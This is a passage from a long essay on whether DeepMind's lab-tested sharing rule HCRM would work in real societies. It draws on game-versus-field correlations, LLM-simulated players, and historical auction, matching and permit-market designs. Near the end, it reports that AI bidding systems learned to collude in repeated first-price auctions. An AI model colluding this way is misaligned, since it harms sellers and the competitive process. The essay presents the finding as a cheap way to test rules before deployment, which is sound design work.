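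Players who can talk may cooperate well under equal sharing, which would leave less for HCRM to improve. They could also explain the rule to one another, which could change how much they like it.

The length of the game could also matter. Isaac and colleagues found that contributions in groups of 10 fell more slowly when more rounds lay ahead. In two games of 40 rounds, contributions fell from 57.5% to 6.8% of the group's money, while in one game of 60 rounds they fell from 51% to 19.2%. These players had taken part in such games before, so learning the rules doesn't fully explain the long decline. A ten-round block may therefore make equal sharing look worse than it would in a group that continues with no known end.

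But the forecasters' poor record is a reason not to rely on guesses like these. Researchers could use the same method to test HCRM directly, studying the sharing rule instead of fines. They would choose settings at random from a stated range, have groups play and vote in each, and see whether a model trained on some settings predicts the votes in others. If HCRM won in nearly all the settings, that would be much stronger evidence for it than another large vote in the original game.

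Such an experiment would still leave out differences between people. Alsobay and colleagues recruited most of their participants on Prolific and admitted only fluent English speakers from the USA, the UK and Canada. They note that researchers know little about how a game's features interact with the population playing it. In MIT Sloan's press release on the study, *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026), Abdullah Almaatouq, one of the study's leaders, warns of "a large gap between these stylized games and real-world settings". He advises policymakers to run this kind of experiment in the setting they care about.

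### Simulated players

Researchers cannot run every game with people, so some of them also use simulations. Democratic AI does this with virtual players, but these are networks that learn from records of one game. A language model has learned from a vast amount of text about human behaviour, so it can at least attempt a game that nobody has played before.

In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2026) tested how well this works. They began with a game in which two players each ask for a sum between 11 and 20, and a player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets a bonus. A player who expects the other to ask for 20 should ask for 19, a player who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. They instructed copies of the language model GPT-4o to reason a certain number of steps ahead, then chose the mixture of instructions that best matched the choices of fewer than 200 real players.

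In four new games with different number ranges, this mixture reduced prediction error by 53% to 73% compared with the same model without instructions. Instructions with no basis in theory, such as personality types or the names of historical figures, sometimes matched one game's data but failed in others. A close match to known results is therefore weak evidence that simulated players will behave like people in a new game.

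For a larger test, Manning and Horton defined a population of 883,320 games, drew 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people each play one. In the average game, the instructed models gave 1.54 times as much probability to the choices people made as the uninstructed model did. If the uninstructed model gave a choice a 10% chance, for example, the instructed ones would give it about 15%. They also did better than two standard theories by factors of 1.38 and 1.48.

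Because the games were a random sample, the result holds on average for the whole population of 883,320 games. It does not guarantee accuracy in games outside that population, or in any single game, since only about three people played each one. The players also made a single decision, with no chance to learn. To predict votes on HCRM, simulated players would have to respond to one another over many rounds and then choose between rules. Manning and Horton tested neither ability. GPT-4o is far from the strongest model available today, and newer models might do better, but they would also have to be tested against people.

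Other researchers simulate large populations without trying to imitate individual people in detail. In *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026), each simulated person has a resource pool and contributes to it and to the pools of their neighbours in a network. The pools grow, and a planner decides how to share each one among the people connected to it. People with too few resources cannot contribute, so a run of bad luck can leave someone unable to take part.

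Cooperation in this simulation fell almost to zero under equal sharing. When payouts were proportional to contributions, about half the people cooperated, but inequality was high, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.65. A planner trained by reinforcement learning raised cooperation to nearly 100% with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3. The researchers then turned what it had learned into simpler rules. In networks where some people have many more connections than others, these rules protect people at the edge from poverty, reward contributions from those with a moderate number of connections, and redistribute money away from the best-connected.

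These results resemble what DeepMind found when real people shared a pool that could run out. The simulation also shows that a good rule may have to treat people differently depending on their place in a network, which groups of four cannot reveal.

But Oin and colleagues tested the planner only on simulated players, who change strategy by a fixed formula based on payoffs. These players don't resent a rule that pays a well-connected neighbour less for the same contribution, and they can't drop connections to get a better deal. The learned rule could fail if real people did either.

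Tests with people therefore support simulation for repeated play in groups of four and for single decisions in a wide range of small games, but not yet for large groups that play under an unequal sharing rule. Researchers could narrow this gap by publishing a simulation's predictions for groups of 20, 40 and 100 under HCRM and then running those games with people. If the errors did not grow with group size, that would be some reason to trust the simulation for groups of 1,000, though much less reason to trust it for a country.

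## Whether choices in games predict conduct outside them

The players in the experiments on group size and punishment knew that researchers were studying them. If a government adopted HCRM, the rule would apply to people going about their ordinary lives, who might behave quite differently from players in a game. Economists have argued about this gap for almost twenty years, and some have tried to measure it by comparing what people do in a game with what the same people do elsewhere.

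### Why behaviour may change outside the laboratory

Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?*, assume that people care about money and also about doing the right thing. In their model, person *i* gets the following utility from an action *a*:

*U*ᵢ(*a*, *v*, *n*, *s*) = *M*ᵢ(*a*, *v*, *n*, *s*) + *W*ᵢ(*a*, *v*).

Here *W* is the effect on the person's wealth, *M* is the moral gain or loss, *v* is the stakes, *n* is the strength of the social norm against the action, and *s* is how closely others are watching. Being watched increases the moral loss from a selfish choice, so people make that choice less often. Higher stakes usually make people more selfish because generosity costs more, although selfishness also does more harm. In an experiment, a researcher is watching and the stakes are small, so people should look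 more generous than they are in most other places.

Much of the evidence on scrutiny comes from the dictator game, in which one player splits a sum of money with another who has no say. In one experiment, players had $10 to split, and 22 of 48 (46%) gave at least $3. When the experimenter could not tell who had given what, only 12 of 77 (16%) did, though Levitt and List note that two other studies cast doubt on this result. In another experiment, the share of players who gave anything rose from 55% to 88% when the screen showed a picture of two eyes.

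The amount of money at stake affects choices less consistently. In one dictator game, raising the sum from $10 to $100 cut the median offer from 40% to 20% of the money, but players in another study gave about the same share of $40 as of $10. The stakes for DeepMind's players were close to $10.

Players also bring outside habits that the experimenter can't control. The Orma of Kenya likened the public goods game to the *harambee*, a local collection for building a road or a school, and gave generously. In a prisoner's dilemma, people cooperate much more when the experimenter calls it the "Community" game than when it is called the "Wall Street" game.

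The people who volunteer for experiments may be unusual too. Al-Ubaydli and List describe a study by Slonim and colleagues, who followed 892 economics students and recorded which ones later came to a laboratory. Those who came had less money to spend, worked fewer hours and did voluntary work more often than the rest.

Finally, a game allows only a few actions. The amount players give in the dictator game changes when they may also take money from the other person. DeepMind's game had no equivalent of concealing income or moving abroad.

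Most of these factors suggest that people would contribute less outside the game. Because HCRM has a threshold, it might then penalise many citizens, even though it seldom penalises players in the game.

### The sports-card dealers

List tested the effect of scrutiny on people who trade sports cards for a living. In his laboratory, a buyer offered a price and the dealer then chose how good a card to hand over. Dealers who received more money supplied better cards, although nothing obliged them to. List then sent buyers to a card show with similar offers, where the dealers did not know they were being studied. These dealers supplied good cards for high prices only when the buyer could check the quality and might come back, which gave them a reputation to protect.

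The economist Colin Camerer disputed both the general argument and this example. According to Al-Ubaydli and List, he accepts that people in a laboratory know someone is observing them, at least under American rules on research. But he thinks researchers can change the other features of an experiment to match whatever setting they care about. He also reanalysed the dealers' choices, focusing on the data where he considered the laboratory and the show most alike. In that analysis, some of List's results were only marginally significant, and in some conditions dealers rewarded high prices more at the show than in the laboratory.

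Al-Ubaydli and List reply that Camerer left out most of the data, including the part that mattered most. Before the dealers heard that a grading service was coming, neither local nor visiting dealers gave better cards for more money. If they had cared about treating buyers fairly, they should have given better cards for higher offers even then. Both sides agree that, for the same prices, dealers supplied worse cards at the show than in the laboratory.

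They also discuss an experiment by Benz and Meier at the University of Zurich, which asks its students to give to two social funds. Students who gave more in a laboratory version tended to give more in real life. But students who had never given to the funds still gave away 75% of their money in the laboratory. (Levitt and List, citing an earlier version of the study, put this figure at 60%.) The game was therefore a better guide to which students were more generous than to how much they would give outside it.

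In *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments*, List (2026) warns that without experiments, economists could only analyse whatever data happened to exist, where it is hard to tell causes from coincidences.

### Seven games and five everyday situations

Most studies compare one game with one behaviour. Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez (2019), in *On the external validity of social preference games*, compared several games with several behaviours in the same people. The details below come from their 2015 working paper of the same title.

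They recruited 363 people through the London School of Economics, mostly current and former students, and invited each of them to take part on three days of the same week. On the first day, participants reported how often they had done things such as giving to charity or carrying a stranger's bags. On the second, they played seven games for money, including a public goods game in which four players had £10 each and contributions were doubled. The task on the third day was a decoy. As participants left with £30 in notes and coins, an assistant asked each of them for help or money.

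| Request | People asked | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Carry two light boxes to the basement | 50 | 88% |
| Lend a phone for a quick call | 44 | 70% |
| Give to a children's charity | 59 | 58% |
| Give to an environmental charity | 73 | 33% |
| Give to the laboratory's research | 48 | 50% |

The seven games yielded eight kinds of decision. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez calculated 48 correlations, comparing each kind of decision with behaviour in the five situations and with all donations combined. Only one was significant, at 0.54, between the amount people sent in the trust game and what they gave to the children's charity. Contributions in the public goods game predicted neither help nor donations, not even donations to the environmental charity, the closest of the five situations to a public good.

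LSE's *Learning about pro social behaviours out of the lab*, a summary of the published study, reports that one of 40 correlations was significant, and that none was after correcting for the number of tests. Even if the games had no connection with the five situations, 40 tests at the 5% level would produce about two significant results by chance.

The games were slightly better at predicting what people said they had done in the past. Three of the eight decisions, including contributions to the public good, correlated significantly with the total score for past good deeds, but none of these correlations was above 0.2.

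However, the study was too small to rule out a weak link. With about 50 people in each situation, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.28 to be significant. If the true correlation were 0.14, a test with 50 people would detect it only about one time in six, and an 80% chance of detecting it would require about 400 people. Even so, if all 40 true correlations had been 0.14, we would expect about five significant results instead of one. The tests aren't independent, because the same people appear in many of them, but the result suggests that the links were very weak.

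### An average correlation of 0.14

*Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023) also includes a meta-analysis of earlier research. In it, 39.7% of the correlations between games and field behaviour were significant, and the average correlation was 0.14.

The square of a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for. Here that is 0.14² = 0.0196, so the games account for about 2% of the differences in how people behave elsewhere. We can also ask how often the game would put a person in the correct half of the population. If both measures follow a bell curve and have a correlation of *r*, someone above the median in the game is also above the median outside it with probability

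1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/*π*.

For *r* = 0.14 this is 54%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

The true average could be lower still, because researchers are more likely to submit, and journals to publish, studies that find a link. Researchers can also easily explain away a failure to find one by saying that the game and the behaviour were not comparable.

However, predicting what one person will do on one occasion is hard for any method. Wang and Navarro-Martinez gave their participants questionnaires on personality and empathy, and none of the scores correlated above 0.15 with donating or interest in volunteering. The standard games predict about as well as these questionnaires.

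### Measurement error

One defence of the games is that choices in them and conduct outside them are both noisy measures. A generous person may refuse to lend a phone, for example, because he is late for a train. *Experimenting with measurement error* (Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv, 2019) points out that such error is everywhere in experiments and makes real relationships look weaker.

Statisticians call the share of variation that reflects stable differences between people the reliability of a measure. If a game has reliability *R*₁ and the field behaviour has reliability *R*₂, the correlation between the underlying dispositions is

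*r* / √(*R*₁ × *R*₂).

If both reliabilities are 0.5, so that half of the variation in each measure is noise, the correlation of 0.14 becomes 0.14/0.5 = 0.28. That corresponds to about 8% of the variation and puts people in the correct half 59% of the time. The result depends heavily on the assumed reliabilities, since values of 0.2 would give 0.70.

Researchers can measure people repeatedly and average the results instead of assuming a value. Navarro-Martínez and Wang (2023), in *Increasing the external validity of social preference games by reducing measurement error*, recorded people's everyday acts of kindness for 14 days and had them play three games on seven occasions. Choices in the games correlated weakly with single acts but predicted kindness much better as the researchers combined more acts and more rounds.

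The formula leads us to expect this. The average of *k* measurements, each with reliability *R*, has a reliability of *kR*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*R*). If one session of a game and one day of behaviour each have a reliability of 0.5, the average of seven sessions has a reliability of 0.88 and the average of 14 days has a reliability of 0.93. Using these averages would raise the observed correlation from 0.14 to about 0.25, close to the corrected value of 0.28.

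The result is good evidence that the games measure a real disposition. But participants reported their own everyday acts, and someone who likes to appear kind may both give more in a game and remember more good deeds. A general disposition is also of limited use to a government. It may predict who is kind on average over a fortnight, but a tax office needs to know whether people will declare their income.

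### Games that resemble the setting

Changing a game can do more than repeating it to improve predictions of conduct outside it. Wang and Navarro-Martinez ran four versions of the dictator game with 440 participants at a university in Barcelona. Each version after the first added one feature of a street collection for charity. A few days after the game, the participants walked through a square where a woman with a bucket asked them to give to a different charity. Some weeks later they received an email about volunteering, and the researchers recorded how far they followed its links.

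| Game | Correlation with donation in the square | Correlation with interest in volunteering |
|---|---|---|
| Share €5 with another participant | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Share €5 with a charity | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Share €5 earned by typing with a charity | 0.58 | −0.04 |
| Earn €4.90 by typing and give to a charity collector in person | 0.65 | 0.03 |

A correlation of 0.65 accounts for 42% of the variation and is enough to place people correctly above or below the median 73% of the time. Most of the improvement came when participants had to earn the money. Like the people in the first two rows, DeepMind's players had not earned their endowments.

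These results support both Camerer's view that researchers can adapt a game to a setting and Levitt and List's view that the standard version leaves out things that matter. Once adapted, however, the game predicted nothing else. The last two versions had no relation to volunteering, and neither did the donations in the square, which had a correlation of only 0.02 with interest in volunteering among 366 people. The last game is also so similar to the collection in the square that its success mostly shows that people who give to one collector tend to give to the next.

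A researcher who wanted to predict how people would respond to HCRM as a tax would therefore need a game in which players earn their income and can hide some of it. That game might predict tax payments quite well but be little help in predicting, for example, how members of a cooperative would share its profits under the same rule.

### Forests, fisheries and farms

Some of the most encouraging results come from people who already depend on a shared resource. Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld studied 49 groups in Ethiopia that manage forests together. They used a game to measure how many conditional cooperators each group had, and the groups with more of them managed their forests more successfully. The conditional cooperators sustained cooperation partly by spending their own time watching over the forest. In Brazil, Fehr and Leibbrandt found that fishermen who contributed more in a public goods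 game exploited their fishing grounds less.

Other field studies found little or no link between choices in games and conduct outside them. Voors and colleagues compared what farmers in Sierra Leone did in a public goods game with what they contributed to a real development project. They concluded that play in such experiments "has no predictive power for behavior in naturally occurring settings". Laury and Taylor used a public goods game to estimate how altruistic people were and found that the estimate had little relation to their gifts to an organisation that plants trees in cities.

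Fewer than half of the 26 studies that Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez sort by result gave a clear answer. Seven found significant correlations between choices in games and conduct outside them, five found none and 14 had mixed findings.

Unlike most of the other studies, the Ethiopian study compares groups. Averaging over a group's members removes much of the noise in individual choices, so a game can help predict a group's conduct even when it is a poor guide to any one member's. This makes the study more relevant to claims about institutions. But 49 groups is a small sample, and good forest management may lead to cooperation in the game rather than the reverse, since people who live with a well-run forest have good reason to expect others to cooperate. The members of each group also knew one another and had their own rules, unlike the strangers who voted on HCRM.

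Stoop and colleagues studied why people behave differently in the laboratory and the field. They turned the public goods game into a fishing task for recreational fishermen, with the same incentives in theory, and found little cooperation. When fishermen played the usual game with money, they behaved much as people do in laboratories. The researchers could therefore rule out the participants and the location, leaving the task itself as the explanation. If people cooperate much less when a payment becomes a fishing decision, their behaviour could also change a lot when it becomes a tax return.

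### What researchers expect the games to predict

Researchers disagree partly because they rarely decide beforehand which behaviour a game should predict. They can then explain any correlation they find with an analogy, or dismiss the lack of one by saying that the game was never meant to predict that behaviour. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025), in *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*, tried to make these expectations explicit by collecting them from published papers and from economists who use the games.

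Papers usually mention settings outside the game. In five leading economics journals, 34 of the 52 papers that met the study's criteria (65%) named at least one setting to which their games should relate. The researchers used a language model to search six more journals and found such references in 382 of 433 papers (88%). The second figure may be too high, because the model also found more references than the researchers did in the five leading journals.

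The references are broad, and a paper that applies its game to politics in general has not made a testable prediction. In the larger search, papers that named any setting named more than four on average. Of those that used public goods games, 65% referred to political and social issues and 43% to groups and teams, but only 6% to taxation.

Navarro-Martinez and Pirla also surveyed 89 members of the main association of experimental economists. About 12% of the examples the members gave for public goods games concerned taxation, and about 13% concerned environmental policy. Specialists therefore consider taxation relevant, but the survey records only their expectations, not whether the games predict tax behavior. To test that, a researcher could announce a measure of tax compliance in advance, have taxpayers play the game, and publish every correlation, including those close to zero.

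### Individuals and averages

Even a strong correlation between choices in a game and conduct outside it would not be enough to justify an institution, because a correlation reflects how people compare with one another, not how much they contribute overall. Suppose five people contribute 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 of their 10 coins in a game, and 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 of 10 outside it. The correlation is perfect, but only one person contributes less than half in the game, while three do outside it. Most of the group would therefore fall below HCRM's threshold outside the game.

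A weak correlation between people's choices in a game and their conduct outside it does not show that a rule tested in the game would fail elsewhere. A new rule might lead everyone to contribute 2 coins more in both settings, even if the most generous players are not the most generous citizens. The average effect would then be the same in both, although individuals' choices in the game did not predict their conduct outside it.

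An experiment by List in an open-air market shows how much behavior in games can differ from behavior outside them. Sellers agreed to fix prices, and he measured how often they cheated on one another. Al-Ubaydli and List report that, among 17 sellers, cheating in an abstract laboratory game correlated only weakly with cheating elsewhere. Versions of the game that resembled the market better predicted which sellers would cheat when they did not know they were in an experiment. The abstract game, however, came closest to matching the overall rate of cheating.

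The average correlation of 0.14 is a reason not to use a person's choices in a game to judge how that person will treat a shared fund, but it is little help in predicting whether HCRM would raise contributions in a country. DeepMind's experiments compared the rules only inside the game. To find out, researchers would have to compare average contributions under HCRM and a rival rule among people who are sharing money they earned and, preferably, don't feel that an experimenter is watching.

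## When laboratory-tested institutions worked in the world

Economists have used small experiments to study or design several institutions that now operate on a large scale, including the US government's auctions of radio spectrum, clearinghouses that assign new doctors to hospitals, and markets in pollution permits. Unlike the studies of donations and kindness, these experiments tested sets of rules, so they are the closest precedent for taking a sharing rule from a game into society. But in each case, the experiments supplied only part of the evidence.

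### Selling radio spectrum

In 1993 Congress told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio and telecommunications, to auction licences for mobile services. Choosing the rules was hard because a licence can be worth more to a firm that also wins the one next to it. For example, a firm might value two neighbouring licences at $10 million together but only $3 million each on its own. If the government sells them one after the other, the firm might pay $5 million for the first and then lose the second, leaving it $2 million worse off.

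The FCC chose an auction in which firms bid on all the licences at once, over many rounds of rising prices. A firm that wants two licences together can watch both prices and drop out before the pair becomes too expensive. This reduces the risk of winning only one but doesn't remove it, because the firm may still hold the highest bid on one licence when a rival takes the other.

Plott (1997), in *Laboratory Experimental Testbeds*, describes how experiments contributed to the FCC's auctions at several stages. Experimenters first tested broad rules while the FCC was still deciding between them. They used the same methods while the auction software was being developed, and their experience helped the people who managed the first real auctions. Before this work began, the government had decided to hold an auction and chosen what to sell and when. Plott approves of its decision to settle the auction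 rules in a separate process, which left the experimenters with a fairly narrow question.

A laboratory suits such a question because the experimenter decides what each licence is worth to each participant and pays them accordingly. If one participant values a licence at $12 and another at $8, an auction that gives it to the second wastes $4. In a real auction, firms keep their valuations secret, so nobody can calculate the loss.

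The first auction took place in July 1994. According to *Money Out of Thin Air*, an account of the sale, it lasted five days, raised $617 million for ten licences and was "viewed by all as a huge success". Starting with a small sale let the FCC look for faults before it sold thirty regional licences that autumn. The revenue doesn't show how much the laboratory work added, since nobody sold the same licences under different rules, and economic theory had also guided the design.

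Some faults appeared. Firms raised bids by far more than they had to, bid on licences they didn't want in order to hide their real targets, and retaliated against rivals by pushing up prices on their licences. In 1997 the FCC fined Mercury PCS $650,000 for using the last digits of its bids to signal to competitors. The experimental economists Porter and Smith say such tactics surprised the FCC but had appeared many times in laboratories, according to *FCC Auction Design*, a summary of their article on the blog Knowledge Problem. The FCC responded with new, untested rules.

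It returned to the laboratory in 2007, when it commissioned experiments comparing the original auction with two designs that let firms bid on a package of licences. A package bid solves the problem in the example above, since the firm either gets both licences or pays nothing.

### Matching new doctors to hospitals

Hospitals competing for new doctors may keep making offers earlier to get ahead of one another, until they are hiring students long before anyone knows how good those students will be. Economists call this unravelling. Many professions have tried to stop it with a clearinghouse, which collects ranked lists from applicants and employers and assigns people to jobs by a formula.

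People are more likely to stay with a clearinghouse if its assignments are stable. An assignment is unstable if some doctor and some hospital would both prefer each other to the partners they received. Such a pair can make a private deal instead, and if enough pairs do, the clearinghouse loses its purpose.

In one method that always gives a stable result, doctors apply to hospitals in order of preference, and each hospital keeps its best applicant so far. Suppose three hospitals have one post each and the preference lists are as follows.

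| Doctor | Preferences | Hospital | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | North, South, West | North | Ben, Ana, Cara |
| Ben | North, South, West | South | Ana, Cara, Ben |
| Cara | South, North, West | West | Any of them |

Ana and Ben both apply to North, which keeps Ben and rejects Ana. Ana then applies to South, which prefers her to Cara and rejects Cara. Cara tries North, which still prefers Ben, and she ends up at West. Cara would rather be at North or South, but both have someone they prefer to her, so neither would make a private deal with her.

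*The Dynamics of Reorganization in Matching Markets*, by Kagel and Roth, started from field evidence. One kind of clearinghouse had stopped participants from matching too early, a problem called unravelling, in a number of labour markets, and another kind had failed to. This record alone could not prove that the clearinghouse's formula made the difference, because markets differ in many other ways. Kagel and Roth therefore created a small laboratory market in which congestion led participants to match too early, and then introduced one of the two clearinghouses. The results reproduced what had happened in the field, provided that a bad match cost participants a lot compared with the cost of matching early. The experiment also let Kagel and Roth watch people move from the old system to the new one, including when the new one failed.

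The case for stable clearinghouses is strong because theory, field evidence and the experiment agree, and each makes up for a weakness in the others. Even so, some professions have abandoned stable clearinghouses. In the USA, gastroenterologists stopped using theirs in 1996 and formally abandoned it in 2000, while other branches of internal medicine kept the same system. Law firms in Vancouver gave up their clearinghouse for trainee lawyers in 1996, although Toronto and Calgary kept theirs. A formula that works well in one market can evidently fail in a similar one, for reasons that have little to do with the formula.

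### Trading permits to pollute

In 1990 Congress limited sulphur dioxide emissions from power plants and divided the limit into permits to emit one ton each. A plant that could cut its emissions cheaply could sell permits to one that could not. To help start the market, Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to hold an auction every year. The EPA sold a reserve of about 2.8% of the permits there, and private owners could offer theirs too.

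Under an odd rule, the auction matched the private seller who asked for the least with the highest remaining bid, and the seller received that bid. Suppose cutting a ton costs Seller A $100 and Seller B $150, and the remaining bids are $250 and $180.

| | Both ask for their true cost | B asks for $90 instead |
|---|---|---|
| Seller A receives | $250 | $180 |
| Seller B receives | $180 | $250 |

Seller B earns $70 more by understating the cost. Seller A then has a reason to ask for less than $90, which gives B a reason to ask for even less. Understating is also risky, because if the second bid were $120 and A had asked for $80, B would sell for $120 and lose $30. Under the more common uniform-price rule, everyone trades at one price and most sellers cannot change it by asking for less, so they have little reason to misstate their costs.

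Cason identified this problem in theory in 1993 and then tested it with people, as he recounts in *What Can Laboratory Experiments Teach Us About Emissions Permit Market Design?* (2010). In *EPA's New Emissions Trading Mechanism* (1996), Cason and Plott compared the EPA's rule with a uniform-price auction in twelve laboratory markets. The uniform-price auction captured more of the possible gains from trade, its prices gave better information about costs, and it adjusted faster when conditions changed. Sellers under the EPA's rule quickly learned to ask for much less than their costs, and some sold at a loss.

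Private sellers then mostly stopped using the real auction. Cason reports that almost no permits changed hands there between 2003 and 2009, apart from those in the EPA's own reserve. He attributes this partly to the risk of selling at a loss and partly to the fact that the auction did not let buyers purchase permits for a series of years at once. In 1994, the government's auditors had recommended a uniform price, partly because of the experiments. The EPA concluded that the law allowed the switch and asked for comments in 1996, but it kept the old rule.

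The flaw did much less damage than the experiments might suggest. In *Auction Design and the Market for Sulfur Dioxide Emissions*, Joskow, Schmalensee and Bailey (1996) studied actual trades and found that the much-discussed design problems "have had no effect on actual market prices". Most firms traded privately or through brokers, who published prices. Joskow and colleagues accept that the flaws could have mattered if the auction had been the only place to trade, and Cason had written in 1993 that private trading might soften them. The experimenters were therefore right about the auction, but their laboratory markets left out the trading outside it that limited the flaw's effect.

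A simpler warning from the laboratory came true in Europe. Cason and Gangadharan (2006) ran permit markets in which traders' emissions rose or fell unexpectedly. When traders could not save unused permits for later, an unexpected fall in emissions cut prices by as much as 90%. In 2007, at the end of the first phase of the European Union's carbon market, prices collapsed almost to zero because governments had issued too many permits and firms could not carry them into the next phase. Economists could have predicted this from theory alone, since a surplus permit about to expire is worth nothing. But the experiment also showed how prices collapse within a trading period, falling sharply once traders learn their actual emissions.

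Regulators in Southern California acted on an experiment. They had planned for all permits in a new market to expire on the same day each year. Carlson and colleagues (1993) ran one laboratory session under that plan and another in which some permits expired in June and the rest in December. Prices soared and crashed in the first session but were much steadier in the second, because a firm short of one type of permit could use the other. According to Cason, this was enough to convince the regulators. Two sessions are very little evidence, though the regulators could follow the reasoning without statistics.

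### How redistribution differs

In these cases the designers could make the real institution resemble the one they had tested. For this reason, Guala (2009), in *From the Laboratory to the Outside World*, regards mechanism design as applied science "under the most favorable conditions". An auction consists largely of rules and software, so the FCC could reproduce the conditions of the experiment by making every bidder use them. A government that adopted HCRM could copy its formula but would control far less of the surrounding conditions.

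| | Spectrum auction | Doctors' clearinghouse | Sulphur dioxide permits | HCRM as a national rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can people avoid it? | Firms need not bid | Yes, by private deals | Sellers can avoid the auction, but plants cannot avoid the limit | Partly, by earning less, hiding income or moving |
| Do people agree on its aim? | Largely | Largely | Yes, once Congress set the limit | No |
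| How much of the institution did experiments cover? | Most of the auction rules | The matching formula | The auction, a small part of the market | One formula for dividing a fund |
| Can people hide what it depends on? | Yes, but bids reveal some of it | Yes, but it asks only for rankings | Hardly, since every chimney has a monitor | Often |

The first row is a serious problem for HCRM. Stability applies to sharing rules too, and DeepMind's players could not leave their groups, so their votes are no evidence of whether such a fund would hold together if people could leave. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, which HCRM broadly follows, a player with 10 coins in a group with three players who have 4 coins each receives 8.8 coins if everyone pays in everything. In a group of four players with 10 coins each, the same player would receive 16. Richer players would therefore form their own groups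 if they could, and the poorer players left behind would each receive 6.4 coins instead of 8.8.

The designers of auctions and clearinghouses also had the advantage of being able to say what a good result was. An experimenter can measure how much of the possible gain from trade an auction achieves, and can count the pairs who would leave their assigned matches for each other. Koster and colleagues used votes as the measure because people disagree about what a fair division is, so their result cannot be checked against an independent standard as an auction's can.

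Experimenters usually ask first whether a new institution does what its designers wanted, and then whether it does so for the reasons they had in mind. HCRM passes the first test, since it won its votes. Its result on the second is mixed, because the simulation predicted that it would win overall but not how much its share of the vote would vary with inequality. When designers only partly understand why a design succeeds, it is harder to know which changes in the setting would make it fail.

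Hidden income would also change the results. If a head player with 10 coins pays in 5 while the three tail players each pay in all 4 of theirs, the head player ends the round with 8.9 coins under the liberal egalitarian rule. But if the head player can hide the other 5 coins, the payment looks like a full contribution and earns a quarter of the fund, or 6.8 coins, which makes 11.8 with the hidden coins. Each tail player receives 6.8 coins instead of 7.8, so the head player's entire gain comes from the tail players, who can't see the deception.

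Permit markets have a milder version of this problem. Any firm can comply by buying another permit at the market price, so in theory all firms have the same incentive to cheat and inspectors need not target particular ones. Murphy and Stranlund (2007) tested this with participants who reported their own emissions and risked inspections and fines. The theory held in most respects, but participants who started with few permits and had to buy more tended to break the rules more often. Power plants that emit sulphur dioxide have monitors on every chimney, which removes most of this temptation. Tax offices have good records of wages but much weaker records of cash earnings and money held abroad.

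People also lobby over the rules, even on technical subjects. Plott describes how firms hired consultants before the spectrum auctions and promoted whichever rules would help them or hurt their rivals. The EPA's unusual auction had a similar origin. According to an account that Joskow and colleagues discuss, House staff pressed for it on behalf of Midwestern states that expected to sell permits, because they thought it would raise sellers' revenue. Schmalensee, who worked on the policy for the administration, spent hours trying to persuade the staff that buyers would not simply bid the most they were willing to pay, but they accused him of not understanding basic economics.

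A redistribution formula would attract far more of this pressure because every household would gain or lose by it. Even small changes would be valuable to some households. If HCRM's threshold moved from half of a person's income to 40%, people who contribute 45% would receive a substantial payout instead of almost nothing. The rule that Parliament or Congress passed might differ from the tested one as much as the EPA's auction differed from an ordinary one.

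### Auctions and taxes designed by AI systems

AI systems have also designed auctions, and researchers can check the results against theory. In their review, Tacchetti and colleagues describe RegretNet, a pair of neural networks that decide who wins each item and what the winner pays. Economists have known for more than forty years how a seller can earn the most from a single item, but even with two bidders and two items they have solved the problem only in part. RegretNet found the best possible design in cases where it is known, and its designs earned more than earlier ones in cases where it is not. Its success in the known cases is a good reason to take the others seriously. Researchers can't check HCRM against theory in this way, because no theorem identifies the fairest way to divide a fund.

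Simulated bidders can also reveal weaknesses in an auction's rules. In one study in the review, AI systems that bid against one another repeatedly learned to collude more often when winners paid their own bid than when they paid the second-highest bid. Telling the systems the lowest bid that would have won made the first kind of auction more competitive. The collusion resembles the tactics that surprised the FCC, and a designer could run such a test cheaply before a sale.

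Work on taxes has relied more heavily on simulation. Researchers later used the AI Economist's approach to study Covid-19 lockdowns, combining a standard model of how the disease spreads with a model of how lockdowns cause unemployment. The system found a policy that was predicted to limit deaths without a large loss of jobs. Tacchetti and colleagues caution that such results are only as reliable as the models behind them. The FCC's spectrum auction had been through theory and experiments before it was used to sell ten licences in 1994. The tax and redistribution rules in the review had been tested in simulations and games, so they are at about the stage the auction had reached before that sale.

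### From volunteers to everyone

A rule can also work less well for everyone else than it did for the people who agreed to test it. Al-Ubaydli and List separate two reasons why a programme can look better than it is. The first is a poor comparison. If parents who sign their children up for Head Start, a US preschool programme, care more about education than other parents, their children might have done better than other children even without it. Comparing them with children who never applied would then make the programme look too good. Researchers can solve this by choosing at random which applicants get a place.

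The second reason remains even after random assignment. Parents may apply because they correctly expect their own child to benefit, in which case the programme really does help applicants more than it would help others. Suppose a sharing rule raises contributions by 3 coins among the 20% of people who would volunteer for a study, and by 0.5 coins among the rest. A perfect experiment on volunteers would find an effect of 3 coins. If a government then applied the rule to everyone, the average effect would be

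0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1 coin.

Two thirds of the effect would disappear, even though the experimenters had made no mistake and the rule affected each person exactly as before. If the rule cost 1 coin per person to run and collect, and each extra coin contributed created 0.6 coins, it would have been worth adopting for the volunteers, where it created 1.8 coins per person before costs, but a waste of money for the country, where it created only 0.6.

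Al-Ubaydli and List also argue that a few replications greatly raise the chance that a finding is true. Suppose one in ten tested ideas is right, and a study detects a real effect 80% of the time and reports an effect 5% of the time when none exists. One positive result then makes the idea 64% likely to be right, and a second, independent positive result raises this to 97%. But if every replication uses volunteers, the results only make researchers more certain about volunteers.

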